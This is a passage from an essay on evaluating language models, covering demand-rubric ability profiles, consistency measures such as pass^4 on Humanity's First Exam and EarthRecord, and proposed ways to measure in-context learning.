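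In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) wrote rubrics for rating questions in advance on 18 kinds of demand, with levels from 0 to 5 and above. Some rubrics cover forms of reasoning, others cover fields of knowledge, and one rates how unusual a question is. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to about 16,000 questions from 20 existing benchmarks, and the researchers compared the ratings with the answers of 15 language models.

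For each kind of demand, a model's ability is the level at which its chance of success falls to 50%. The 18 abilities form its profile. Suppose a model has an ability of 3.5 in quantitative reasoning, the slope a is 2, and a question demands little else. The formula gives the model a 73% chance of success at level 3 and a 5% chance at level 5. Real questions make several demands at once, so Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program to predict success from all the ratings. They reported an accuracy of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. On unfamiliar kinds of question, predictions based on the ratings were more accurate than predictions made directly from the wording.

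An accuracy of 88% is hard to interpret without a baseline. If a model answers 80% of the questions correctly, a program that always predicts a correct answer will be right 80% of the time. The results on unfamiliar questions are more informative, because they suggest that the ratings capture something about questions that also applies outside the benchmarks Zhou and colleagues started with.

Profiles could help in the dispute over whether models recite or reason. Adding 27 and 62 in base 9 requires little knowledge and only simple reasoning, but the question is unusual. A model that adds well in base 10 but badly in base 9 would be weak on unusual questions, not on quantitative reasoning in general. Wu and colleagues had to write a new test to find this weakness in GPT-4, but a profile might reveal it from existing questions if enough of them were unusual.

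But the rubrics describe what a question requires when it is solved in the expected way. In the puzzle that asked for the color in the middle, Claude sorted the values and returned the second smallest, so a tester would have learned little about Claude's method from a rating for spatial reasoning. GPT-4o's judgment of what is unusual is also a guess about training text that outsiders mostly can't inspect. If a model was trained on close copies of a benchmark's questions, its profile will include reasoning that the model did not need to answer them.

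### Being right every time

A model can also get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions form 136 families of four, each with one original question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

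Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and measured success in three ways. Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that are right. Pass@4 requires at least one of four attempts to be right, and pass^4 requires all four. The family versions of the last two also account for the variations.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. They all reached 100% on the family version of pass@4, so they could do every kind of task in the test. When they had to be right consistently, their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. The lowest score among all the models was 18.6%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less there than on text.

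Part of this drop is arithmetic. If errors are random, any accuracy below 100% produces a gap that grows with the number of attempts. A model that gets 97% of attempts right will get four in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. Pass^4 adds information mainly when errors are not random. A model that always fails the same 3% of questions scores 97% on pass@1, pass@4 and pass^4, while one that fails each question 3% of the time scores almost 100% on pass@4 and 89% on pass^4.

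*EarthRecord* (2026), a test in which AI agents answer questions about land change from satellite images, includes results that make this distinction visible. Each model answered 226 questions three times:

| Model | Right on an average attempt | Right all three times | Expected if errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.8% | 85.4% | 70.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.4% | 18.6% | 6.6% |

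The last column is the first column cubed. Claude Opus 5.5 gave 76 wrong answers, 60 of them on 20 questions that it missed on all three attempts. Most of its failures were therefore on questions it could not answer, at least with that setup. GPT-6 Luna answered 100 questions correctly on only one or two of the three attempts, so for this model one attempt is a poor predictor of the next.

*Humanity's First Exam* has a less typical sample of questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from early 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and if reviewers agreed that a failure would look absurd. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the scores don't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general. They could be too low for that, because the exam leaves out easy questions that all five models always answered correctly.

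### Which of them measures learning from examples?

As originally proposed, none of the four measures tests learning from examples. Two models could both score 80% on a task after ten solved examples, one because it knew the task from training and the other because it worked the task out from the prompt. Both might score 90% after fine-tuning, and they could also have the same perplexity on ordinary text, the same ability profile and the same consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* is especially far from measuring this kind of learning. Kelly and colleagues planned a category for analogies, where the solver applies the relationship in one pair to another, but the exam has no questions in that category.

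Perplexity comes closest to measuring in-context learning, though it was not designed for that. A model predicts each token from the tokens before it, so if a programmer invents a function name at the top of a file, the model can use that first appearance to predict the name further down. This is in-context learning in the broad sense, but perplexity is averaged over the whole text, which mixes this learning with what the model learned in training.

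| Measure | What it measures as proposed | A version that would bear on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Ecological evaluation | What a model can do after training on the task | Train the model to use examples, then test it on new rules with its weights fixed |
| Perplexity | How well a model predicts text, from knowledge and context together | Compare the probability of an answer after matched and mismatched examples |
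| Ability profile | Which demands of knowledge and reasoning a model can meet | Rate how much of the rule the solver has to take from the examples |
| Consistency | How reliably a model does what it can do | Require right answers to several different questions about each new rule |

nostalgebraist's principle applies to learning as well as to ordinary tasks. If a text predictor has no reason to show that it can add, it may have no reason to show that it can learn, and the remedy would be to reward it for using examples. Garg and colleagues did something like this when they trained a transformer on millions of few-shot prompts. The old objection returns too, since that training presumably gave the transformer the ability to learn linear rules and did not just reveal it.

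For perplexity, the tester could show a model the same example questions and answers twice, once in the right pairs and once shuffled, and calculate

gain from the pairs = average of log₂ [p(right answer | matched examples) / p(right answer | shuffled examples)]

If the right answer has a probability of 40% after matched examples and 10% after shuffled ones, the gain is 2 bits. Both prompts reveal the topic and the format, so their effect mostly cancels out. The gain would still be too high if the shuffled pairs misled the model, as they may with large models. A third condition, with the questions and answers in separate lists, would help detect that.

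This calculation needs the model's probabilities, which many companies don't reveal, whereas consistency can be measured from answers alone. In the small puzzle where the rule was to give the middle color, a solver with the wrong rule could match all three demonstrations and still be right on some test grids by luck. If such a rule gave the right answer on half of all grids, it would pass five different test grids only 3% of the time. A score that required all five would be harder to earn by luck, although a model might still recognize a rule it had practiced. ARC-AGI-3 counts how many actions a system needs, so it measures how quickly the system learns a game as well as whether it succeeds.
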